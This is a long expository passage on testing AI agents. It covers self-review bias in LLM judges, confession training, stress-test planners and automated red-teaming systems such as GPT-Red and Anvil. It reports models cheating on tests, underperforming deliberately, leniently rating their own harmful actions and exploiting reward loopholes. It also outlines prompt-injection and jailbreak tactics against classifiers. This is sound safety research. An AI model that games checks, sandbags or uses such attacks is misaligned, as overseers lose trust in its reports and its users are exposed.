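The researchers ran the software's own tests to find out which patches worked. They then used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer that guesses at random scores 0.5.

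For patches written by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format. This means the reviewer ranked about 1, 11 and 8 in every 100 pairs the wrong way round, respectively. Ratings rose most for the broken patches, which a review is supposed to catch.

In a security test, the researchers planted unsafe instructions in code comments that appeared to come from the project's maintainers, such as an instruction to write a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the instruction. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals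 in the opposite direction were one-fifth to one-tenth as common.

Stating who had written a patch had little effect on how a model rated it. In a fresh conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own output. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently help.

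The bias was strongest on-policy, when the model judged output it had generated itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer that tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore find it nearly perfect, then rely on it to review its own output, where it does worse. Planted flaws have the same weakness because someone else wrote them, so an agent may find them more readily than its own. To measure recall for self-review, the company needs some violations that the purchasing agent produced itself.

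Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tests, and the bias did not appear in every combination of model and task. It was weaker and less consistent in question answering. The size of the bias in long agent runs is unknown, although Anthropic saw something similar when fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs of a real system that the model had explained away in the original run. Khullar and colleagues observed the bias in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, even though the outcome can look like collusion between an agent and its monitor.

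### Training a model to confess

Reviewing an answer in the same conversation has an advantage, because the model can still draw on everything that led to the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to keep this advantage while removing the incentive to look good. A version of GPT-5 Thinking can add a *confession* to its answer, in which it lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties.

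During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test and reports this in its confession keeps the reward for cheating and receives a second reward for reporting it honestly.

The method assumes that an honest report is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking successfully, so faking earns more reward on average. In the confession, however, the model can show how it cheated. If the grader accepts this evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than a lie that fools the grader half the time.

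OpenAI tested the idea with a grader that was bad at counting words. For example, when a user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The grader's ability to detect such failures fell during training. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

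Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of breaches it failed to confess also depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Almost all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. A purchasing agent that interprets a $500 limit as applying to each payment would not confess to placing three $400 orders. The tests put pressure on the model to misbehave in its answers but were not designed to make it lie in its confessions, so they provide little evidence about a model with a strong reason to hide what it did.

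Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved round of training. After training, the model more often described its bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the developers would not release a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the limit. Because confessions follow a fixed format, they may also leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, which might still be visible in the model's reasoning.

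Some models confess to things they do not appear to have done. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to traits such as inventing citations or promoting itself on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A judge therefore needs to check confessions, as with any other reported violation.

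Training a model to confess could also change how it does its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model produces its main answer.

### Which arrangements help

The company can start by moving the review to a fresh conversation, though this helps more in some tasks than in others. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a review in a new session clearly beat a repeated review in the original one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no significant advantage over a single review in the original session. The fresh reviews had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for the single reviews. F1 combines recall with the share of reported errors that are real, so both kinds of review missed many errors, raised many false alarms, or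 did both. A fresh context can make a model less lenient towards its own work, but it doesn't help if the model lacks the ability to recognise the errors.

Neutral wording also takes no extra effort. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate sets of story elements that language models had selected. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised average scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (5% to 10% of its range), regardless of which model had made the selection. When Khullar and colleagues stated who had written a patch, the differences were typically within 5% of the range, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

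*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a related bias, in which models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. The predictions about a generic agent matched the models' actual behaviour at least as well. The company could therefore ask the model what an agent with these instructions would do, without saying that the model is that agent.

An outside test can help more because it gives the reviewer new information. McAleese and colleagues note that self-correction has generally worked more clearly when the model received extra information while correcting. For the spending limit, the test could be a program that adds up all orders for the same purchase. For customer records, it could be a filter that compares outgoing emails with the customer table.

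Tests that the agent writes for itself are less useful. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed submissions from agents that wrote engineering simulations and checked their own work. In 71 of these submissions (28.5%), the code and the agent's reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or error. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both its code and its expected results. In another, it replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output. A test written by another model avoids this problem only if the two models don't share the error.

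Another round of review can also be less useful than it looks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes an experiment in which a second round increased false alarms by 62% and reduced overall performance. Eloquent self-criticism can be equally misleading. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a teenager's writing and explained their reasoning after learning the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet its judgements showed the strongest bias.

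Models are also poor at reporting what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven leading models could tell when a user's suggestion had affected their answer. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, the same as guessing, to 0.66. Special training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86. To find out whether a supplier's email caused an unapproved payment, the company can replay the day several times with and without the email and compare how often the agent pays.

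## Planning inside a simulated or learned world to find unsafe trajectories

A planner can produce new runs, whereas a model that reviews its own work can only judge existing ones. The planner needs a *dynamics model*, a program that predicts what will happen after each action, so that it can simulate thousands of working days without paying any real invoices. Engineers write some dynamics models, such as flight simulators, by hand and train others on recordings of the real world. For the purchasing agent, a language model that makes up suppliers' replies could serve as a learned dynamics model.

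### Searching for the smallest margin

The planner also needs a score for how close each run came to a breach, such as the largest unapproved payment for the spending rule. Subtracting that payment from $500 gives a *margin*, which is −$120 for a payment of $620. If *c* is the margin and *f*(*x*) is, as before, the trajectory that follows from the disturbances *x*, the planner looks for

the *x* that minimises *c*(*f*(*x*)).

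A margin below zero means the rule was violated. Corso and colleagues describe formal languages that let engineers write rules with words like "always" and "until", and a program can then calculate the margin automatically. The margin can be hard to minimise because it does not always change smoothly as the disturbances change, and because the quantities with the largest numbers can dominate when a rule combines several. One remedy is to measure the margin for each quantity separately and have the program select which one to reduce in each round.

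What the company learns from a violation depends on what the planner controls. If the planner chooses only prices and suppliers' emails, and the agent chooses its own actions, a violation is evidence of what the agent would do. If the planner also chooses the agent's actions, a violation shows only that the agent's tools make it possible, which is still useful for testing the company's payment controls.

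### One search algorithm, step by step

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the event sequences it has tried. Each run earns a reward, which is higher the closer the run came to a breach. Applied to the purchasing agent, one round of the search would go as follows:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the first request of the day, the program follows branches it has tried before. At each point it picks the event with the highest value of *Q* + *k*√(ln *N* / *n*). Here *Q* is the average reward of the runs that included the event, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of times the program has reached this point, and *k* sets how much the program explores.
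2. *Expansion.* When the program reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. *Rollout.* From there it picks events at random until the day ends.
4. *Update.* It scores the whole run and adjusts *Q* for every event along the path.

The square-root term raises the scores of events the program has rarely tried. Suppose the program has reached a point 100 times. It tried email A 90 times, with an average margin of $60, and email B 10 times, with an average margin of $100. If the reward is minus the margin and *k* is 100, A scores −60 + 23 = −37 and B scores −100 + 68 = −32. The program tries B next, although A has the higher average reward so far.

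Because the number of possible emails is practically endless, the program also has to limit how many it tries at each point. With Lee and colleagues' settings, it would have tried about 25 different events at a point it had visited 100 times. The algorithm doesn't write the emails itself, but a language model trained to attack would be well suited to writing them.

### Finding the likeliest failure

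A planner with enough freedom can almost always cause a failure. In a driving simulator, for example, it can make an oncoming car swerve at the last moment, when no driver could avoid the crash. *Adaptive stress testing*, the method that Lee and colleagues developed, therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

At each step, the planner's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus if the run failed and a penalty equal to the margin if it did not. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failing run earns the highest total. For example, before the bonus, an overspend that requires three one-in-100 events scores −13.8 and one that requires a single one-in-1,000 event scores −6.9, so the planner favors the second.

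Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They received it as a compiled program and could not read its internal state, so their planner chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduced the same flight, so anyone could replay a failure.

The planner searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 18 of them it found a way for the aircraft to come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In encounters between three aircraft, the planner found cases where all three received conflicting messages and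 followed the same instruction. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The researchers chose risky starting positions and the planner then chose the events, so the 18 cases do not mean that 18% of encounters are dangerous. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X let aircraft come that close about once in 5,700 encounters. The estimated probability of each failure also depends on the simulator. This one left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic, so the researchers considered some of the failures even rarer than estimated. In the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a failure was impossible or the planner had missed it.

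The method can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the planner when only one of them failed. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 28 flights, from 10 encounters, in which only ACAS X failed. When they searched for flights in which only TCAS failed, it found 39, from 22 encounters. A company could use the same comparison after updating its agent, to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

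*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) later applied adaptive stress testing to software that predicts an aircraft's flight path. The paper reports that the method found more failures than random simulation or an older search method, and that these failures were more severe and more likely.

### Using the failures of earlier agents

The rule about customer records has no useful margin, so if leaks are also very rare, the planner has almost nothing to learn from.

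Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, solved this problem for two simulated agents, a racing car that must not hit a wall and a human-like figure that must not fall over. After training, the typical figure fell once in about 110,000 attempts. By the rule of three, random testing would need over 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the figure's entire training used.

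Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often. The researchers used records from training to teach a neural network to predict whether the agent would fail, given its starting position and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until it failed.

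| | Attempts to find one failure, random testing | Attempts to find one failure, guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Human-like figure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor (medians over five agents).

The researchers also used the predictor to estimate how often the agent fails. They tested the starting positions it rated as risky more often, then corrected for this by importance sampling. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 attempts for the human-like figure instead of 510,000. Estimating the failure rate is a harder test of the predictor than finding one failure, because the estimate becomes unreliable if the predictor overlooks a whole group of failures.

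The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictor must get the ranking of situations by risk roughly right, but it doesn't need to estimate how often the final agent fails. Rerunning the exact starting positions that defeated earlier versions is simpler but can miss failures. When the researchers tried this, one of the humanoid agents stayed upright from all of those positions but still fell from others.

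Records from earlier versions of the purchasing agent might show which kinds of invoice it tends to misread. They would be much less useful if the agent had learned late in training to behave well whenever it suspected a test, because no earlier version would have failed in that way. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones when estimating a failure rate, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against a poor predictor, but random tests would also fail to reveal an agent that recognises tests.

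### Asking a person about imagined trajectories

All these searches relied on an existing simulator and a constraint that a program could check. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that aims to do without both. It trains a dynamics model on recordings of the environment and a *reward model* to predict whether a person would call each moment good, neutral or unsafe. The agent will later try to maximize predicted reward, so errors in the reward model can lead it to do something the person never wanted.

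To find such errors before the agent acts, a planner invents trajectories inside the dynamics model. It looks for four kinds:

- trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree most
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, some of which will turn out to exploit a mistake in the reward model
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which show the person what the model considers unsafe
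- trajectories that differ most from those the person has already labelled

The person labels every moment, the reward model trains on the new labels, and the planner starts again. A setting called *λ* controls how realistic the trajectories must be. At zero, the planner can produce impossible situations, and at very high values it can only produce what the dynamics model predicts. For the rule about customer records, a planner like this could show a manager invented emails with more and more personal details to learn how much the manager would allow.

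In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal but started its test in the opposite corner, near the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised all the unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which could only query places the agent had visited, recognised none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also exposed an error in the reward model during training. The first high-reward trajectories lay beyond the goal because the model wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in the same direction.

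This success is little evidence about learned dynamics models, because the researchers wrote the map's dynamics model by hand and let the planner jump straight from the starting point to any other position. They also designed the task so that the comparison methods would rarely see the trap, and a program stood in for the person. A car-racing game was a better test because its dynamics model had learned from images. ReQueST again did better than the comparison methods, but the trajectories worked best when they had to follow the dynamics model closely. Removing the low-reward trajectories did the most harm, since the car rarely left the road unless the planner tried to make it.

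### A three-dimensional test with human contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform so that the dynamics model could learn to predict what the agent would see. Others then spent 10 hours watching predicted videos and drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. Of these videos, 500 showed random actions and 200 came from a planner searching for very high or very low predicted reward.

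Standard reinforcement learning produced an agent that collected all three apples, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST produced an agent that collected two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training. The falls during ReQueST's training were all mistakes by contractors, who were supposed to explore without falling. When the researchers threw out the recordings that contained falls and collected new ratings, the finished agent was about as safe as before.

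So the dynamics model did not need recordings of disasters, but people still had to explore close to the edge. That may be acceptable in a game but not with a real lorry. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some accidents give little warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so recordings of careful behaviour might contain nothing that resembles the accident.

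The researchers had hoped that people could eventually check a finished agent inside the learned world before releasing it, but their learned world was not accurate enough. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. More data helped, but the improvement seemed to level off at around 100,000 recordings.

The agent also found a loophole in the bonus for eating an apple. The researchers had added this bonus because the drawn curves rewarded being near an apple, and the program detected eating by a sudden drop from a high predicted reward. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple and turned sharply away so that the apple left its view, collecting the bonus repeatedly. The planner had searched for errors in the learned reward, apparently without including the bonus.

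### When the model of the world is wrong

A small error in a dynamics model can hide a violation. A car braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 m. If an obstacle appears 35 m ahead, the car will hit it at about 7 m/s.

Suppose a learned model uses a deceleration of 6 m/s², perhaps because it was trained only on data from dry roads. It predicts a stopping distance of 400/12, or about 33 m, so the car appears to stop with almost 2 m to spare and the planner reports no violation. A better search algorithm or a thousand times more computing power would not change the result, because the model contains no crash to find. The search has zero recall for this kind of failure, even if it finds every crash that does occur in the model.

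The opposite error produces false alarms. For example, a model might be right about ordinary braking but have hardly any data on drivers who pump the brake pedal rapidly, and wrongly predict a deceleration of 2 m/s² in that case. With an obstacle 60 m ahead, the real car stops after 40 m, but the modelled car needs 100 m and crashes. A planner that minimises the margin will select for such errors. If it compares 10,000 ways of braking and the model is badly wrong about only one in 1,000, the ten false crashes will be at the top of its list.

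A planner looking for violations exploits errors that make the learned model too pessimistic, while an agent looking for reward exploits errors that make it too optimistic. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes the exploitation of optimistic errors as one way that prediction errors lead to unsafe actions. A violation found in a learned model is only a candidate until the company has replayed the reported crash on a test track or in a more accurate simulator, which can expose a false alarm.

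Errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If a simulated office predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only about 55% of its 30-step days will be free of errors. A long run is therefore more likely than a short one to contain a false alarm or miss a violation.

One precaution is to work with a range of values. If the engineers know only that the car's deceleration lies between 4.5 and 6 m/s², its stopping distance lies between about 33 and 44 m. If the planner reports a possible crash whenever any value in the range leads to one, it will flag the obstacle at 35 m. It will also flag an obstacle at 42 m, which the real car would avoid.

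### Looking ahead while the agent is working

An agent can also use a dynamics model to avoid violations as it works. The apple-collecting agent did this by using the model to simulate 128 random sequences of 100 actions, taking the first 50 actions of the best sequence, and then planning again. Even with 50 machines, an episode that lasted about 15 seconds in the game took 15 minutes to compute.

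*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes SMBPO, an algorithm that reduces computation by simulating the future during training. Starting from situations the agent has already met, SMBPO simulates the next ten steps and penalises any that end in a violation. The agent learns from these simulated steps, so it doesn't need to plan at every moment afterwards.

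Looking ahead matters because some situations are *irrecoverable*. The agent has not broken a rule yet, but every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation. The car is in such a situation when it is 35 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. Since it takes four seconds to stop, it has to look about four seconds ahead to avoid such situations. A purchasing agent may have to look much further. If it signs a contract it can't cancel, and the price rises above the limit in the second year, looking ten steps ahead won't reveal the violation.

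Thomas and colleagues prove that an agent will choose safe actions under certain conditions. Any irrecoverable situation must lead to a violation within *H* steps, and the penalty *C*, which the agent pays at every step after a violation, must satisfy

*C* > (*r*max − *r*min) / *γ*^*H* − *r*max.

Here *r*max and *r*min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The further away the violation is, the larger the penalty must be for the agent to take it into account. With rewards between 0 and 1 and *γ* = 0.99, the penalty must be above 0.11 for *H* = 10, 1.7 for *H* = 100, and about 23,000 for *H* = 1,000.

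The dynamics model must also predict a set of possible next situations that always includes the real one. The agent judges each action by the worst situation in the set. If some action, judged this way, is at least as good as earning the smallest reward forever without a violation, the proof guarantees that the agent's chosen action is safe. In unfamiliar situations the set may be so large that no action passes this test, so the guarantee does not apply. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that an engineer has specified which situations are violations.

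The car model that assumes braking at 6 m/s² fails the condition on predictions because it places the point of no return 33 m from the obstacle instead of 40 m. An agent that relies on this model could keep driving until it was too late to stop.

The algorithm Thomas and colleagues ran differs from the one their proof covers. It uses several neural networks to represent uncertainty, with no guarantee that their predictions include the real outcome. It also averages over those predictions, because judging by the worst one seemed to make the agent too cautious. In tests on four simulated robots, it did about as well as other safe-learning methods or better, with a fraction of their violations. The robots still had some violations, so the proof is better evidence for the general approach than for any particular agent trained this way.

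### When the agent and the searcher use the same model

Wang and colleagues argue that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe. A model that learns only what its task requires may leave out facts that matter for safety. For example, a model trained to predict prices and delivery dates might not track who is copied on each email. In models that generate realistic video, convincing images can hide mistakes in the physics.

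Their survey also covers systems in which one network both predicts the future and chooses actions, or in which the predictor also evaluates the agent. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail together. If the car's driving software and the planner that tests it both wrongly assume a deceleration of 6 m/s², the software will brake too late and the planner will report that it brakes in time. A proof that no crash can occur in the model would rely on the same wrong assumption.

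According to the survey, the value of evaluating an agent with a dynamics model depends on whether the model is sufficiently independent of the agent and covers the conditions in which the agent will work. A company that relies on a search that found no violations should therefore compare the model's predictions with new measurements, especially in situations close to a violation. For the car, a braking test at 20 m/s on a wet road would show that it needs 40 m to stop instead of 33.

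## Language models trained to attack other models, or themselves

In *automated red-teaming*, a language model writes inputs for the real agent and uses the agent's responses to write better ones. Because the search runs the real agent, it does not need to predict what the agent will do. The company may still simulate the suppliers and the bank, but the agent makes its own decisions. Unlike the tree search that tested aircraft, a language model can also write a supplier's email.

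### Red-teaming as a search

The *state space* of this search is everything the attacker could send. If the attacker plays a supplier who controls only the body of an email, that means every possible email body, or every possible series of them if the agent replies. The *goal* is a violation that the judge accepts, such as an unapproved payment above $500. The *operation* produces the next attempt from earlier ones. It can be as simple as swapping words, or it can use a model that reads the whole exchange and tries to write a better attempt.

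One round against the purchasing agent might go like this:

1. *Propose.* The attacker sends an invoice for $620 with a covering email.
2. *Observe.* The agent prepares the payment, then stops and asks its manager for approval. The attacker reads the agent's reply and, if the company allows it, the agent's tool calls.
3. *Score.* The judge gives 0 if the agent ignores the invoice, 0.5 if it prepares the payment and 1 if it pays. This attempt scores 0.5.
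4. *Revise.* The attacker keeps the parts of the email that seemed to help and changes the rest.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes much the same loop, in which the attacker drops failed attempts and develops the successful ones further. The intermediate score matters most at the start, when every attempt fails and the attacker must still choose which failure to build on.

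Attackers commonly disguise the purpose of a request, split the request into harmless-looking steps, or reword it until it gets past a filter. For agents, the most important attack is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants an instruction in material the agent reads for another purpose, such as a web page or an email, so anyone who can email the purchasing agent can try it.

An attacker can improve during a single search by reading the results. Developers can also train it so that it starts the next search with better ideas. Training can lead the attacker to repeat whatever works, as the Gopher searcher did with its question about being invisible. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier automated attackers that either repeated known attacks or produced new ones that failed. One remedy is to train the target at the same time. Once the target resists the repeated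 attack, the attacker gets no reward for it and has to find another.

### GPT-Red and its defenders

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, through *self-play*, in which attacker and defender improve by playing against each other. GPT-Red faced a varied group of defender models in many simulated settings. Each setting specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack.

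GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, while the defenders earned one for both resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a purchasing agent could protect itself from malicious emails by ignoring all emails, including legitimate purchase requests.

OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on text into a usable assistant. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

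To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt a public prompt-injection contest whose scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, so in at least 71% of the scenarios GPT-Red found a weakness that the humans missed. The humans succeeded in at most about 15% of the vulnerable scenarios (13/84), so a company relying on them alone would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable GPT-5.1 was.

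The 84% does not measure GPT-Red's recall, because nobody knows how many of the other scenarios were also vulnerable, or how many further weaknesses each scenario contained. The comparison also depends on how many attempts each side made, which OpenAI's announcement does not include. A second test gives some evidence that the training helped. On ten data-theft scenarios absent from its training, GPT-Red got a coding agent to leak data in more cases than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to attack.

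OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's *direct* prompt injections in settings that OpenAI had kept out of training. An attacker usually types a direct injection into the conversation and hides an indirect one in other material.

The settings were new to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had already trained against GPT-Red's style of attack. GPT-Red had finished training, so it could not train against GPT-5.6 in turn. The figure is good evidence that the model learned to resist this attacker, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a different attacker or a GPT-Red retrained against it. OpenAI reports that further self-play continues to find new attacks that break existing models.

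At a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 1,400 attempts if the attempts were independent. A program can send that many emails in an afternoon. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each reply and the defender may be immune to a whole family of attacks.

Some of the improvement seems to extend beyond a single test. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol also failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no sign that the model was simply refusing more requests.

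### One model playing both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that uses a single model as both attacker and defender, whereas GPT-Red and its defenders were separate models. The model receives an instruction to attack, then one to defend. The attacker starts from a *seed*, a short description of a harmful request or of a harmless one that resembles it. It rewrites a harmful seed to look innocent and a harmless seed to look suspicious. The defender answers, and another model judges the exchange.

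The defender earns or loses points for whether its answer is harmful and for whether it was right to refuse. If both parts are worth one point, the main cases are:

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's points | Attacker's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Answers normally | +2 | −2 |
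| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

The last row discourages the defender from refusing everything. The attacker does better when the defender refuses a harmless request than when it answers normally, so the attacker has an incentive to search for needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game. The judge gives each prompt and answer a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker to lower. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The theorem states that at such an equilibrium the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The reasoning is short:

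1. The defender could always refuse, and Liu and colleagues assume that a plain refusal scores 0. Since no change would help the defender at equilibrium, its average score *v* must already be at least 0.
2. If any prompt led to a score below *v*, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt. Since no change would help the attacker either, no such prompt exists.
3. Every prompt therefore leads to a score of at least *v*, and *v* is at least 0.

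"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. If the judge scores each payment separately, a defender at equilibrium may still split an $800 purchase into two orders of $400. If the defender picks its words partly at random, the theorem covers only its average score for each prompt. A defender whose answers to a prompt score −1 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise averages 0.35, which satisfies the theorem.

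Real training may not reach the equilibrium. It improves each side in small steps, using only the attacks that the attacker tries, so an attacker that has stopped improving may just be stuck. The two sides can also cycle. The defender learns to resist one trick, the attacker switches to another, and the defender forgets the first while learning the second. The game that Liu and colleagues trained on also differs from the one in the proof, because the attacker can only rewrite seeds and earns extra points for keeping their original intent.

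Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to achieve in practice. The theorem is also difficult to use as a certificate, because to confirm that a trained model has reached the equilibrium, a developer would have to show that no better attack exists, which is what the search was meant to find out.

The measured gains are a better reason to use the method. Self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker settled into a few patterns whatever the seed. The researchers measured diversity with SBERT, a program that places sentences with similar meanings close together. Defenders trained through self-play scored 65.5% better on WildJailbreak, a test of disguised harmful requests, than defenders trained against fixed attacks. Letting each side reason privately before its move made attacks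 45.3% more diverse and reduced needless refusals.

Attacks that are worded differently do not necessarily exploit different weaknesses. For example, two very different emails can exploit the same gap in the agent's rules. An attacker with the defender's weights may also be unable to generate attacks that the defender has no concept of.

### Anvil against human testers

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an automated internal method that found *jailbreaks* at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and the bounty pays outsiders who find one. The safeguards here were *classifiers*, separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic declared the goal met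 on October 6.

The Anvil system runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, summarises Anthropic's technical post about Anvil. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, but Anvil relies mainly on Claude's own reasoning to decide what to try next.

The biosecurity test described in Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) compared Anvil with the best human entry on 24 combinations of eight questions from the bounty and three generations of classifiers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours. In one of the bounties, human testers had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

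The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they provide less information than 24 independent ones would, but a result this lopsided would probably hold after correcting for that. How Anthropic judged severity matters more. Its stated test for the goal was to report whether its internal findings were more substantial in aggregate than the bounty's, so the company was judging its own work against the bounty's. 智东西 reports the severity ratings but does not explain the scale.

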